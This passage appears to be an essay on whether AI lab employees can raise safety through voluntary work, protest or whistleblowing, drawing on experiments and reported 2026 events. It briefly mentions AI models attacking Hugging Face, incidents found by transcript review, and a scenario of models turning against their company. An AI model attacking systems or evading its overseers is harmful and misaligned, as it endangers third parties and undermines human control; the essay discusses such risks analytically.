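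In a lab, junior researchers might therefore leave best-shot research to a famous colleague, and the most careful engineers might relax once they knew that a careless colleague would determine the level of safety for everyone. The careful engineers would be right that taking more care themselves would not help, but they could use the time to help the careless colleague.

People also misjudge how group size affects their influence. In *Illusions of efficacy*, Kerr (1989) found that participants in a threshold game correctly saw that one person matters less in a larger group. But in two further experiments where group size did not affect a person's influence, participants still felt more influential in small groups. Kerr thought they were misapplying a rule of thumb from everyday life.

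In a fourth experiment, people judged the group's chances instead of the individual's. When a third of the members had to contribute, people generally thought small groups were more likely to succeed, even where large groups had the advantage.

| Chance that each member contributes | 3 members, 1 needed | 9 members, 3 needed | 30 members, 10 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 91% | 98% |
| 20% | 49% | 26% | 6% |

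A large group is safer if members are fairly willing, because a few refusals hardly matter. But when members are mostly unwilling, a small group is more likely to happen to include enough willing people.

Kerr's finding matters most when nobody knows how much work is enough. In the earlier example, each day of checking had a 1-in-100,000 chance of making the difference, however many colleagues were also checking. An engineer at a lab of 5,000 would probably feel less useful than one at a lab of 50, and might do less, even though a day of checking by either had the same chance of making the difference. Opp, Hartmann and Hartmann studied political participation and likewise concluded that research doesn't support the usual assumption that members of large groups judge their influence correctly.

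### Eight mice and €10

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested whether people behave worse when they are unlikely to be pivotal. In Bonn, 124 participants each decided alone whether to take €10 and have a healthy young mouse killed, or take nothing and let it live. Another 128 decided in groups of eight, with eight mice to a group. Each person still received €10 for choosing the killing, but if even one member chose it, all eight mice died. (The animals were surplus laboratory mice that would otherwise all have died, which participants learned only afterwards.)

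Of those who decided alone, 46.0 per cent took the money, compared with 58.6 per cent of those who decided in groups (p = 0.04). The effect on the mice was much larger, with 46 per cent dying when people decided alone and all of them dying when people decided in groups.

The choice follows the same rule as signing a letter. Someone who thinks her refusal has a one-in-four chance of saving the mice should take the €10 unless the mice's lives are worth more than €40 to her. Participants estimated the chance that all seven others had refused, and those who thought it low were much more likely to take the money (a correlation of −0.54). But 17.9 per cent of those who were certain their choice would make no difference still refused the money, presumably because they thought killing was wrong whatever the others did.

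Most participants greatly overestimated their influence. Half of them put the chance that everyone else had refused above 10 per cent, and a quarter put it above 35 per cent. Because 58.6 per cent of participants took the money, the real chance was about 1 in 480. This mistake made them behave better, as Falk and colleagues calculated that with accurate beliefs, practically everyone who decided by weighing consequences would have taken the money. In a second experiment, participants chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a children's cancer charity. People in groups became more selfish when they played again, but people deciding alone did not.

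A lab might get less voluntary safety work if its staff learned how little each of them could change. A lab with enthusiastic staff may therefore be relying partly on their overestimating their own influence, though that doesn't justify misleading them.

Underestimating one's own influence can also serve as an excuse. In *and besides, I probably couldn't have made a difference anyway*, Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland (1997) found that when cooperating cost more, people cooperated less and also thought cooperating would do less good. A second experiment supported the explanation that they were justifying themselves. An overworked engineer who says that her check wouldn't have mattered may have decided to skip it before she thought of that reason.

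The same could be true of the people in Bonn, who gave their estimates just after choosing. But in the charity experiment, spectators with no money at stake made very similar estimates, so self-justification probably wasn't the main cause. The difference between deciding alone and deciding in a group doesn't depend on those estimates.

### Ten people in a careless company

People who work on AI safety disagree about how much influence a few employees have. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris imagines a rushed AI company whose leaders pay lip service to the risk that its models will turn against it. Ten employees take that risk very seriously. They have little political capital, so all they can do is make it easier for the company to tolerate them than to fire them.

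Shlegeris, who works at the safety research organisation Redwood Research, thinks that ten such people could still lower the risk substantially. Like many start-ups, the company would let people act without asking, as long as they didn't get in anyone's way. The ten would need measures that used little computing power and were very easy for colleagues to comply with, because the company would undo anything that made other people's work harder. They could keep anything complicated within their own team. Many more people who share their worries work at other companies and independent organisations, and could design research for the ten to use.

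Several commenters thought this much too hopeful. One, drawing on experience at Google, objected that there are "approximately zero useful things" an employee can do without disturbing anyone else's work, since even getting the information to run a check usually means bothering another team. Another added that busy people treat a system that barely works as finished, so anyone who wants to change it has to offer them something in return for the risk of breaking it. Others worried that the company would isolate its teams from one another, or decide that people with these concerns were troublesome and stop hiring them.

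They also disagreed about computing power. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3 per cent of the company's supply. A commenter who had argued for that number said that ten of about 1,000 researchers would get 1 per cent by headcount, but could get more because some of their projects would plainly be reasonable on other grounds. The sceptic with experience at Google also started from 1 per cent but lowered it to about 0.3, because safety work generally uses less computing power than building models and the company would value it less.

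This tenfold gap matters less than it seems. If the company spent $10 billion a year on computing, 0.3 per cent would be $30 million, or $3 million for each of the ten, and the sceptic thought that people could do useful safety work with that share. Colleagues' time is scarcer. A measure that takes five minutes a week from each of 1,000 researchers takes 83 hours a week in total, about as much as two of the ten work. The sceptic accepted that checking afterwards how the company had used its own models might cause little enough trouble to last, so the two sides seem to disagree mainly about how many such measures exist.

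They also had different people in mind. Shlegeris's claim is about ten very thoughtful employees, and a defender of the claim agreed that some of them would need a political skill that is unusual among safety researchers, so ten employees chosen at random might achieve very little.

An eleventh person would also add less than each of the first few. Shlegeris said that his argument doesn't apply to Anthropic, where many people would already try to put reasonable precautions in place. An engineer there is probably right to feel more dispensable than she would at a careless company.

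### A broken promise and a withdrawn threat

OpenAI's Superalignment team began with far more support than Shlegeris's ten. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, led it with Jan Leike, and in 2023 OpenAI promised it 20 per cent of its computing power. Both men left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", as Axios reported in *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). OpenAI disbanded the team and said it was spreading the work across the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that the company needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model.

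It's unclear how much computing power OpenAI promised. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* describes the promise as a fifth of the company's total computing power. A commenter on Shlegeris's essay recalled it as a fifth of what the company had "to date", spread over four years, which would be far less. Suppose a company starts with 100 units a year and doubles its supply annually. It would use 1,500 units over four years, and a fifth of the initial 100 would be 1.3 per cent of that total.

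Leike didn't say how much the team received. But if a team that was led by a founder and had been publicly promised resources struggled to get them, ten people with neither advantage should not count on 3 per cent.

Staff had more success over the agreements that OpenAI asked them to sign when they left. The company had threatened to take back stock options from people who didn't cooperate, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, said he had given up his equity so he would be free to criticise the company. In 2024 the policy became public and Altman withdrew the threat. Departing employees probably deserve some of the credit, because the controversy was about how the company had treated them. It was also an easy concession, because it didn't slow down any product.

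The "Right to Warn" letter cannot have caused that reversal, because it came afterwards. More than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it, about half of them anonymously. They asked companies to accept open criticism and not to retaliate against anyone who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its existing anonymous hotline and safety committee. This reply is not evidence that the letter changed anything, because OpenAI only expressed agreement and described measures it already had.

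The clearest case of employees forcing a company to act had happened a few months earlier, when nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman. Transformer noted that Leike, Kokotajlo and two other colleagues known for their concern about safety seem not to have signed. All four had left by the following May. Employees can have enormous leverage when almost all of them want the same thing and the value of their shares depends on it, but voluntary safety work rarely meets either condition.

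### What companies conceded in 2026

Companies agreed to their employees' requests more often in 2026, but it is hard to tell how much the employees influenced those decisions. Altman spoke in favour of slowing AI development soon after the "Pacing the Frontier" statement appeared. But he also said that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so his support can't be counted as a concession to employees.

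On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Altman said OpenAI would give outside evaluators more access. Coxon may have influenced him, but so may the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, pressure from lawmakers, or Anthropic, whose lead Altman said he was following.

About three weeks later OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. They denied it, and Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In an open letter they asked the company to keep its promise about outside evaluators and to preserve people's ability to monitor what its models do. OpenAI said that it agreed and that it was already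 finalising contracts with evaluators, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). The letter may therefore have changed nothing on evaluators either.

The firings could reduce the influence of the staff who remain, whichever account is true. The three fired researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, 2026). If employees can't tell what the company permits, the cautious ones will avoid even some things it allows.

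In the autumn, Anthropic partly gave way on a draft federal law it had been promoting privately. The draft would have let only the US Commerce Secretary ask a court to halt the training of a dangerous model, and would have stopped states from requiring companies to publish safety plans. After the draft leaked and drew fierce criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state law, but by early November it had not offered to let states halt training themselves. Most of the criticism that became public came from outsiders, so the concession is better evidence of the influence of public pressure than of staff.

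### Would a lab mind losing them?

That account of Anthropic's bill comes from Rob Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* (2026). Wiblin, who works at the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks staff have more power than these cases suggest. He argues that companies fear their employees will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. He adds that many company leaders want to do the right thing, so objections from inside can succeed without any threat. Lazzaro had also suggested that a company's position on safety might be starting to matter to recruits (*AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, 2024).

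OpenAI's statement about the firings gives this some support. The company praised the three researchers' willingness to "speak up and challenge ideas" and repeatedly insisted that it never fires people for raising concerns. It would have had no need to say this if it didn't care what its other employees and potential recruits thought.

On the other hand, the company fired them while lawmakers and the press were watching closely. Within a few months in 2024, it had lost eight people known for their concern about safety, and it responded by closing the team that several of them came from. Talented people still wanted jobs there. A company that hopes to keep its researchers in general may be content to lose those who object most.

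A threat to leave also works only above a threshold. Suppose a safety measure would delay a product at a cost of $500 million, and replacing a good researcher costs $20 million. The company should give way if it expects to lose more than 25 people. If 100 sign a letter threatening to leave but management thinks each has only a 10 per cent chance of doing so, it expects to lose ten people, or $200 million, and will refuse the measure and accept the departures. The same 100 people could easily win a measure that cost $50 million. So Wiblin's argument is most convincing for modest requests, or when a large part of the staff is serious about leaving.

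### Staying or leaving

Whether a worried employee should leave depends on what her replacement would do. Suppose an engineer's assigned work adds 10 units of risk a year by making models more powerful, while her voluntary safety work removes 4. The table compares her with a replacement of similar skill, and with the best one the company could find if her skills were rare.

| | She stays | Similar replacement | Less able replacement |
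|---|---|---|---|
| Risk that assigned work adds | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Risk that voluntary work removes | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Net risk added | 6 | 8 | 4 |

If the company can easily replace her, it will be more dangerous without her, because the new engineer will do the assigned work nearly as well but skip most of the voluntary work. If it can't easily replace her, her leaving will make it less dangerous. Her next job also matters. If she could remove 3 units of risk a year at an independent organisation, the total after she left would be 5 even if the company hired a similar replacement, and leaving would be slightly better than staying.

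Falk and colleagues warn that people use a "replacement logic" to excuse themselves. They quote Andrew Fastow, who was finance chief of the energy company Enron when it concealed huge losses. He said that if he had refused, the company would have found another finance chief, "but that doesn't excuse it". An employee who tells herself that somebody else would build the model anyway should at least be consistent and ask whether somebody else would also run the safety checks that make her feel indispensable.

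Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, though he says it depends on their skills. In his experience, most of those who left found the company unpleasant or thought their research would go better elsewhere, and most did not criticise it publicly afterwards. Another commenter counted about six people who had left OpenAI with strong public criticism. A third thought that hardly anyone had left purely in protest, and that none of those few had seen staying as a real option. If that is right, telling them they would have had more influence inside does not address why they left.

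A public resignation can achieve something that quiet work inside the company cannot. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* (2026) that former employees speak about the risks much more freely than current ones, who face cultural pressure and sometimes lack permission. He also quotes Nate Soares, who has long tried to interest US lawmakers in the dangers of AI. After Coxon resigned, Soares went to Washington to meet one representative and found about six coming in with urgent questions. However, the Hugging Face attack had already made lawmakers more receptive, and those who have heard one warning may learn little from later ones.

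Mowshowitz also reports Robert O'Callahan's resignation from Google. His team was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he left because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Google can presumably find another chip engineer, so unless his skills were very rare or his example moves other people, his resignation will have done little to slow AI, even if it eased his conscience.

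### The lab next door

Even employees who persuade their company to be more careful may achieve less than they hope, because the company still has rivals. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies may all want to develop AI responsibly and still neglect safety if being first is valuable enough. Each would be careful if it could rely on the others to be. They thought companies more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, gain a lot from cooperating and lose a lot if nobody does, and when a company that doesn't cooperate gains little and does little harm to those that do. They suggested joint research, more outside oversight, incentives to meet safety standards, and correcting mistaken beliefs about the race.

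OpenAI's own rules reflect the pressure to keep up with competitors. Rodriguez notes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) that the company said in 2025 it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones. But she notes that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security, so competition doesn't rule out every expensive precaution.

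*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. With more companies in the race, each devotes a larger share to speed, and success by any one of them is more likely to lead to a catastrophe. When there are enough companies, they keep racing even though winning has a negative expected value for the winner.

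A made-up example shows why a company might stay in a race even when winning has a negative expected value. Suppose two companies are racing to build a system that has a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, in which each would lose 100. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains 50. The expected value of winning is therefore 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100, or −10. But a company that drops out while its rival continues can expect −40, since the catastrophe would hit it anyway, whereas one that stays in with an even chance of winning can expect −25. Both therefore stay in, although both would be better off if both dropped out.

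The same model offers some hope, because if one company can convincingly commit to being slower and safer, its rivals should slow down too, according to a Harris School of Public Policy (2026) article about the research. Employees might help make such a commitment convincing, because they would know if the company broke it and could tell outsiders. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can also cause delay, because companies may put off releasing AI systems to learn from their rivals' experiments without the risk.

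The value of a precaution at one company therefore depends on whether other companies adopt it. Suppose four companies each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 34 per cent. If staff at one company halve its risk, the overall chance falls to 31 per cent. If the other three adopt the same precaution, it falls to 19 per cent. An employee may do more good by writing up her method for rivals to copy than by using it herself. But if the precaution slows her company down and a more careless rival takes its place, the overall chance could rise. This is another reason to prefer measures that take little of colleagues' time.

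### When models do much of the work

AI systems now do much of the labs' own work, which changes how much difference an hour of an employee's time makes. Anthropic has said that its Claude models write more than 80 per cent of its internal code, according to Axios. When the company searched for more incidents like those of July 2026, a model reviewed 9.2 million transcripts. At a minute per transcript, a person working full time would have needed about 77 years to review them all, and an engineer who volunteered for a four-hour afternoon would have read 240.

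People still have to decide what to do with the results, and they can make mistakes, as when Anthropic's reviewers wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed training environments. When machines produce warnings faster than people can judge them, an hour of rechecking dismissed warnings may prevent more harm than an hour of looking for new ones. An engineer who is good at directing models might also need only an hour to start safety research that would once have taken a week.

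However, her colleagues can do the same, so automation may make her both more productive and easier to replace. It could also weaken the threat to leave, which depends on the company needing its staff. The same tools also speed up work on making models more powerful, at her company and its rivals. 80,000 Hours (2026) urged lab staff in October 2026 to ask whether events had made their projects obsolete and, if so, to move immediately to something more useful. That seems sensible for anyone whose voluntary work is mostly reading and sorting.

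### Keeping a record of requests

Most of what we know about staff influence comes from requests that companies granted in public. Employees probably make many more in private, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of those fail. Staff could keep a dated list of every safety measure they ask for and what happens to it, and share the list with the outside evaluators who now work inside some labs.

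The list would be more informative if compared with one from another company. Suppose staff at one lab ask for 50 measures in a year and get 20, but a rival introduces 12 of those 20 at about the same time without anyone there asking. Staff pressure then probably accounts for about eight of the 20, unless the rival was copying the first lab.

Employees with more proposals than time to argue for them could also use a lottery to measure their influence. If staff at several labs had 100 proposals, they could submit them all and draw lots to choose 50 to argue for in person. Before the draw, each person would write down how much she expected her arguments to raise a proposal's chances. If the companies then adopted 20 of those 50 and ten of the rest, the difference would probably not be luck, and arguing for a proposal would have raised its chances by about 20 percentage points. An average guess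 of 50 points would mean that staff overestimated their influence, as the people in Bonn did, while an average of five would mean that they underestimated it and were giving up too easily.

Departures could show whether replacements do the same voluntary work. The best cases would be people who left for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a partner's new job in another city. If the number of optional tests on their old teams fell and stayed low after a replacement arrived, those people were hard to replace. If it recovered within a few months, somebody else had been ready to do the work.

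## Do rewards, penalties and assigned duties increase safety work?

A lab can pay people for safety work, write the work into their jobs, or leave it optional and make sure that nobody suffers for doing it. Olson would expect a reward to help as long as only those who contribute receive it. But if people volunteer from conscience or for reputation, payment might reduce the moral satisfaction or reputation they gain from the work, and the lab could end up with less safety work.

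### Small payments and small fines

In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) sent 180 Israeli high-school students out in pairs to collect money for charity. Pairs who heard only a speech about the cause collected 239 shekels on average. Pairs who were also promised 1 per cent of what they raised, paid from separate funds, collected 154, and those promised 10 per cent collected 219. In a second experiment, university students answered 50 test questions for a flat fee. They got about 28 right with no further reward, 23 when each correct answer earned a tenth of a shekel, and between 34 and 35 when it earned one or three shekels.

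Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, explain this by people's wish to seem generous rather than greedy, to themselves and others. An unpaid collector is plainly working for the cause. When a collector is paid, nobody can be sure of the motive, so the work earns less respect, and the payment has to make up for that loss. Ariely, Bracha and Meier (2009), in *Doing Good or Doing Well?*, found that money made people work harder for a charity in private but had little effect when others were watching.

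Suppose the engineer whose day of checking takes 1 unit of effort and returns 0.2 also gets 0.9 units of satisfaction from being conscientious. Her total benefit is 1.1, so she does the check without a reward. If a reward worth 0.3 makes the check feel like a chore and halves her satisfaction, her benefit falls to 0.2 + 0.45 + 0.3, or 0.95, and she stops. A reward of 0.5 would be enough for her to resume. A colleague who takes no pride in checking would need 0.8. In this example, a reward of 0.3 reduces the number of people checking from one to none, while a reward of 0.8 raises it to two.

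Small penalties can also backfire. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which began fining parents about $3 for collecting a child more than ten minutes late. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra time. Punishment raised contributions in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, but the penalties there could be large enough to wipe out most of what a free-rider earned in a round.

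These results are a reason to be wary of small payments, such as a $50 voucher for each reported fault. They aren't an argument against counting safety work towards promotion, because a promotion at an AI lab is not a small payment.

### Bonuses for a shared result

In 1995 Continental Airlines promised each of its roughly 35,000 hourly staff $65 for every month in which the airline ranked among the five most punctual big US airlines. Holmstrom's theory of teams suggests that this bonus should have had little effect, because a baggage handler whose extra effort raised the chance of earning it by 0.1 percentage points would gain only 6.5 cents on average.

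*Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines* (Knez and Simester, 2001) studies a bonus that Continental paid its own staff but not the outside contractors who handled its flights at some airports. Punctuality improved more at the airports where Continental's staff handled the flights. Knez and Simester attribute this to employees working in small groups, whose members could see who was delaying a flight and had a reason to press them. The bonus came with new management and a wider recovery plan, which may have affected Continental's staff more than the contractors, so the bonus may not explain the whole difference.

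Everyone at the gate notices a late flight within minutes. Lapses in a test environment are rarely that obvious, so colleagues would not know whom to pressure. A lab that copied Continental's scheme would do better to reward something its teams can see, such as finishing every scheduled check.

Paying people when nothing goes wrong would be riskier. Suppose each member of a ten-person team gets $2,000 for a quarter without a reported incident. Someone who finds a break-in that nobody else has noticed would cost her team $20,000 by reporting it. Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it kept looking after its first search, and this bonus would discourage people from continuing to look.

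Under-reporting is common even without such a bonus. In a survey of 98 industrial workers by Pransky and colleagues (1999), fewer than 5 per cent had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but over 85 per cent had had symptoms caused by work. There is little evidence that bonuses make this worse. The US Government Accountability Office's 2012 review, *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs*, found only two studies that had tested the effect on reporting, and neither found a link. The experts it consulted still thought that rewarding low injury rates could discourage reporting. A lab would be unwise to rely on those two studies, because such rewards give people an obvious reason not to report.

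### Who takes on work that earns no promotion

If a lab offers no reward for safety work, the work falls to whoever is most willing to do it. In *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability*, Babcock, Recalde and colleagues (2017) put students in groups of three and gave each group two minutes for any member to click a button. If nobody clicked, each member earned $1. If someone did, that person earned $1.25 and the other two earned $2 each. Over ten rounds with changing partners, women clicked 3.4 times on average and men 2.3 times.

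The difference disappeared in single-sex groups. All-male groups found a volunteer about as often as all-female ones, so men were evidently willing to volunteer when no women were present. In another version, a fourth player asked one of the three to volunteer. Women received 44 per cent more requests than men, and they agreed 76 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for men. The pattern also appeared outside the laboratory. When a university asked 3,271 academics to volunteer for committees, 7.0 per cent of the women and 2.6 per cent of the men did so.

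This complicates the advice to ask three people by name instead of appealing to a whole department. Asking by name gets the work done, but a manager in a hurry will ask whoever said yes last time. An engineer who spends six hours a week on checks that earn no credit has 34 hours left to compete with equally able colleagues who have 40. Managers could assign the checks by lot or in rotation. They could also count the checks towards promotion, which would make people less reluctant to do them.

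### What predicts volunteering in other industries

Psychologists who study workplace accidents distinguish safety compliance (following required procedures) from safety participation (voluntary efforts such as helping colleagues work safely). They also measure "safety climate", employees' shared impression of how much their organisation really values safety.

In *A Study of the Lagged Relationships Among Safety Climate, Safety Motivation, Safety Behavior, and Accidents*, Neal and Griffin (2006) surveyed staff at an Australian hospital twice and followed its accident records for five years. Members of work groups with a better safety climate later became more motivated to work safely, and more motivated people later reported more safe behaviour. Groups whose behaviour improved went on to have fewer accidents. Clarke's (2006) meta-analysis, *The Relationship Between Safety Climate and Safety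 Performance*, found that climate was more closely related to participation than to compliance, though the further link to accidents was weak. Another meta-analysis, *Safety at Work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011), covered 186,440 people in 203 samples and found that a supportive environment was the resource most consistently associated with safety.

Most of this research relies on self-reports, and someone who likes her employer may rate both its climate and her own behaviour generously. It also doesn't show why climate matters. Staff who believe that management values safety may expect to be rewarded for safety work, or they may expect their colleagues to do their share.

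In interviews, people who work on AI ethics describe getting little support or recognition from their organisations. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations. Much of the work responded to outside pressure, and it often depended on individuals who did it on top of their official roles, with little recognition. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 technology workers who had trouble getting attention for ethics in companies organised around product launches and numerical targets. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on, and raising issues was personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's About Power*, found that software engineers' finances and immigration status limited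 what they felt able to do about their concerns.

Few of these people worked at today's leading labs, and those who agree to be interviewed about ethics may be unusually frustrated. But disasters in other industries have similar causes. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that incentives lead people to work on making a product perform better rather than on safety, which they see as a source of cost and delay. The paper recommends senior jobs dedicated to safety, and rewards for "curmudgeons", meaning relentlessly critical thinkers.

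### What AI labs reward

In September 2026 Reuters reported on frominside.ai, where people from the industry said that labs celebrate those who build models more than those who urge caution. Because these people chose to speak out, their statements are weak evidence of what most staff experience, but they match the interviews.

The companies' published safety policies add little on this question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria. On risk culture, eight of the 12 scored 10 per cent or less. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75 per cent, for building awareness of risk into engineers' daily work, interviewing engineering teams about early warning signs and holding regular safety drills. On making it safe to speak up, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90 per cent. Anthropic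 had promised an anonymous channel, protection from retaliation and no contracts that would stop people from criticising its safety record. OpenAI scored 25 per cent because it mentioned a whistleblower policy in its framework but made no promise against retaliation.

These scores measure what companies have written down, and some written promises commit them to very little. xAI got 50 per cent on risk culture partly for saying that it might survey its employees. How managers respond to concerns is better evidence. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which 20 members of Congress say that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models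 could ship on time. If this account is accurate, the executives put the schedule ahead of a correct warning that two employees had volunteered.

The California Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has identified, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

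### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired the safety researchers Balesni, Korbak and Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The company had suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. In September its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones, and saw that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, gives both sides' accounts.

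OpenAI says that the breach went beyond what the three described in their open letter, and that it remains "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, as Financial Express reported. The researchers, who deny leaking anything, say that they received different reasons for their dismissal:

| | Reason the researcher was given | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | He was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR |
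| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets from what he shared |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she reported the mistake within minutes |

OpenAI later said that using Signal was unapproved but was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said that Wang's access to the email was not itself a problem. Korbak wrote that nobody gave him any details or put anything in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

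Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI might be unable to publish its evidence without revealing the secrets it was trying to protect. But as Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* points out, a company that had retaliated would have every reason to be just as vague. The remaining staff therefore can't tell whether it is safe to raise their own concerns.

That uncertainty can outweigh a bonus. Suppose an engineer would lose $1 million in pay and shares if she were fired. If she thinks a frank talk with an outside evaluator carries a 2 per cent chance of this, the talk has an expected cost of $20,000. Clear written rules that cut the chance to 0.1 per cent would reduce the cost to $1,000. Korbak has asked companies for such rules. His own case suggests that assigning the work isn't a substitute for them, because talking to METR was already his job.

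The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to pull back from METR, but in November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It promised them "deep access" to its models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The terms are less encouraging for employees who want to raise concerns. If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when the company has declined to confirm something. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,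 welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI calls this a first phase and says assessors may ask to speak to other staff.

### Whom the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws offered Kokotajlo little help when he risked nearly $2 million in shares to be free to criticise OpenAI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that these laws protect people who report violations of the law, but the risks that worried him were not illegal.

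California has since closed part of this gap. Its law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and bars developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

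Everyone on a Californian contract is protected when reporting a violation of SB 53. But only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The law therefore protects volunteers least. For example, if a dangerous flaw breaks no law, a member of the safety team who reports it is covered, but a product engineer who reports it may not be.

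Protection also depends on whom they tell. The text published by Counsel Stack lists the state attorney general, federal authorities, anyone with authority over the employee, and covered colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. It doesn't list outside safety organisations, so the law probably wouldn't have protected Balesni's exchanges with Greenblatt, whatever they contained. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill's protections, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. That could exclude people at a firm like Irregular, which built the test environments with the open internet connection.

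Developers must also run an anonymous channel for covered employees, send monthly updates to anyone who has reported a concern, and summarise reports for officers and directors every quarter. Officers and directors do not receive reports that accuse them, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. The monthly updates may be the most useful part for people who doubt that speaking up makes any difference, because they will learn whether anyone acted. Every employee must also receive and acknowledge a written notice of these rights each year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

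A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further by covering contractors and former employees, and by protecting reports that a company failed to respond to specific dangers to the public. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to get it passed quickly in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

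Even a broad law helps only people who can show why they were fired. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

### Assigning the work

Making safety work compulsory can produce a lot of it quickly. If the 150 product engineers whom Anthropic reassigned in spring 2026 each did 160 hours of safety work a month for three months, they would complete 72,000 hours. It would take 2,000 volunteers, each giving four hours a month, nine months to do as much, and they might not choose the tasks that most need doing.

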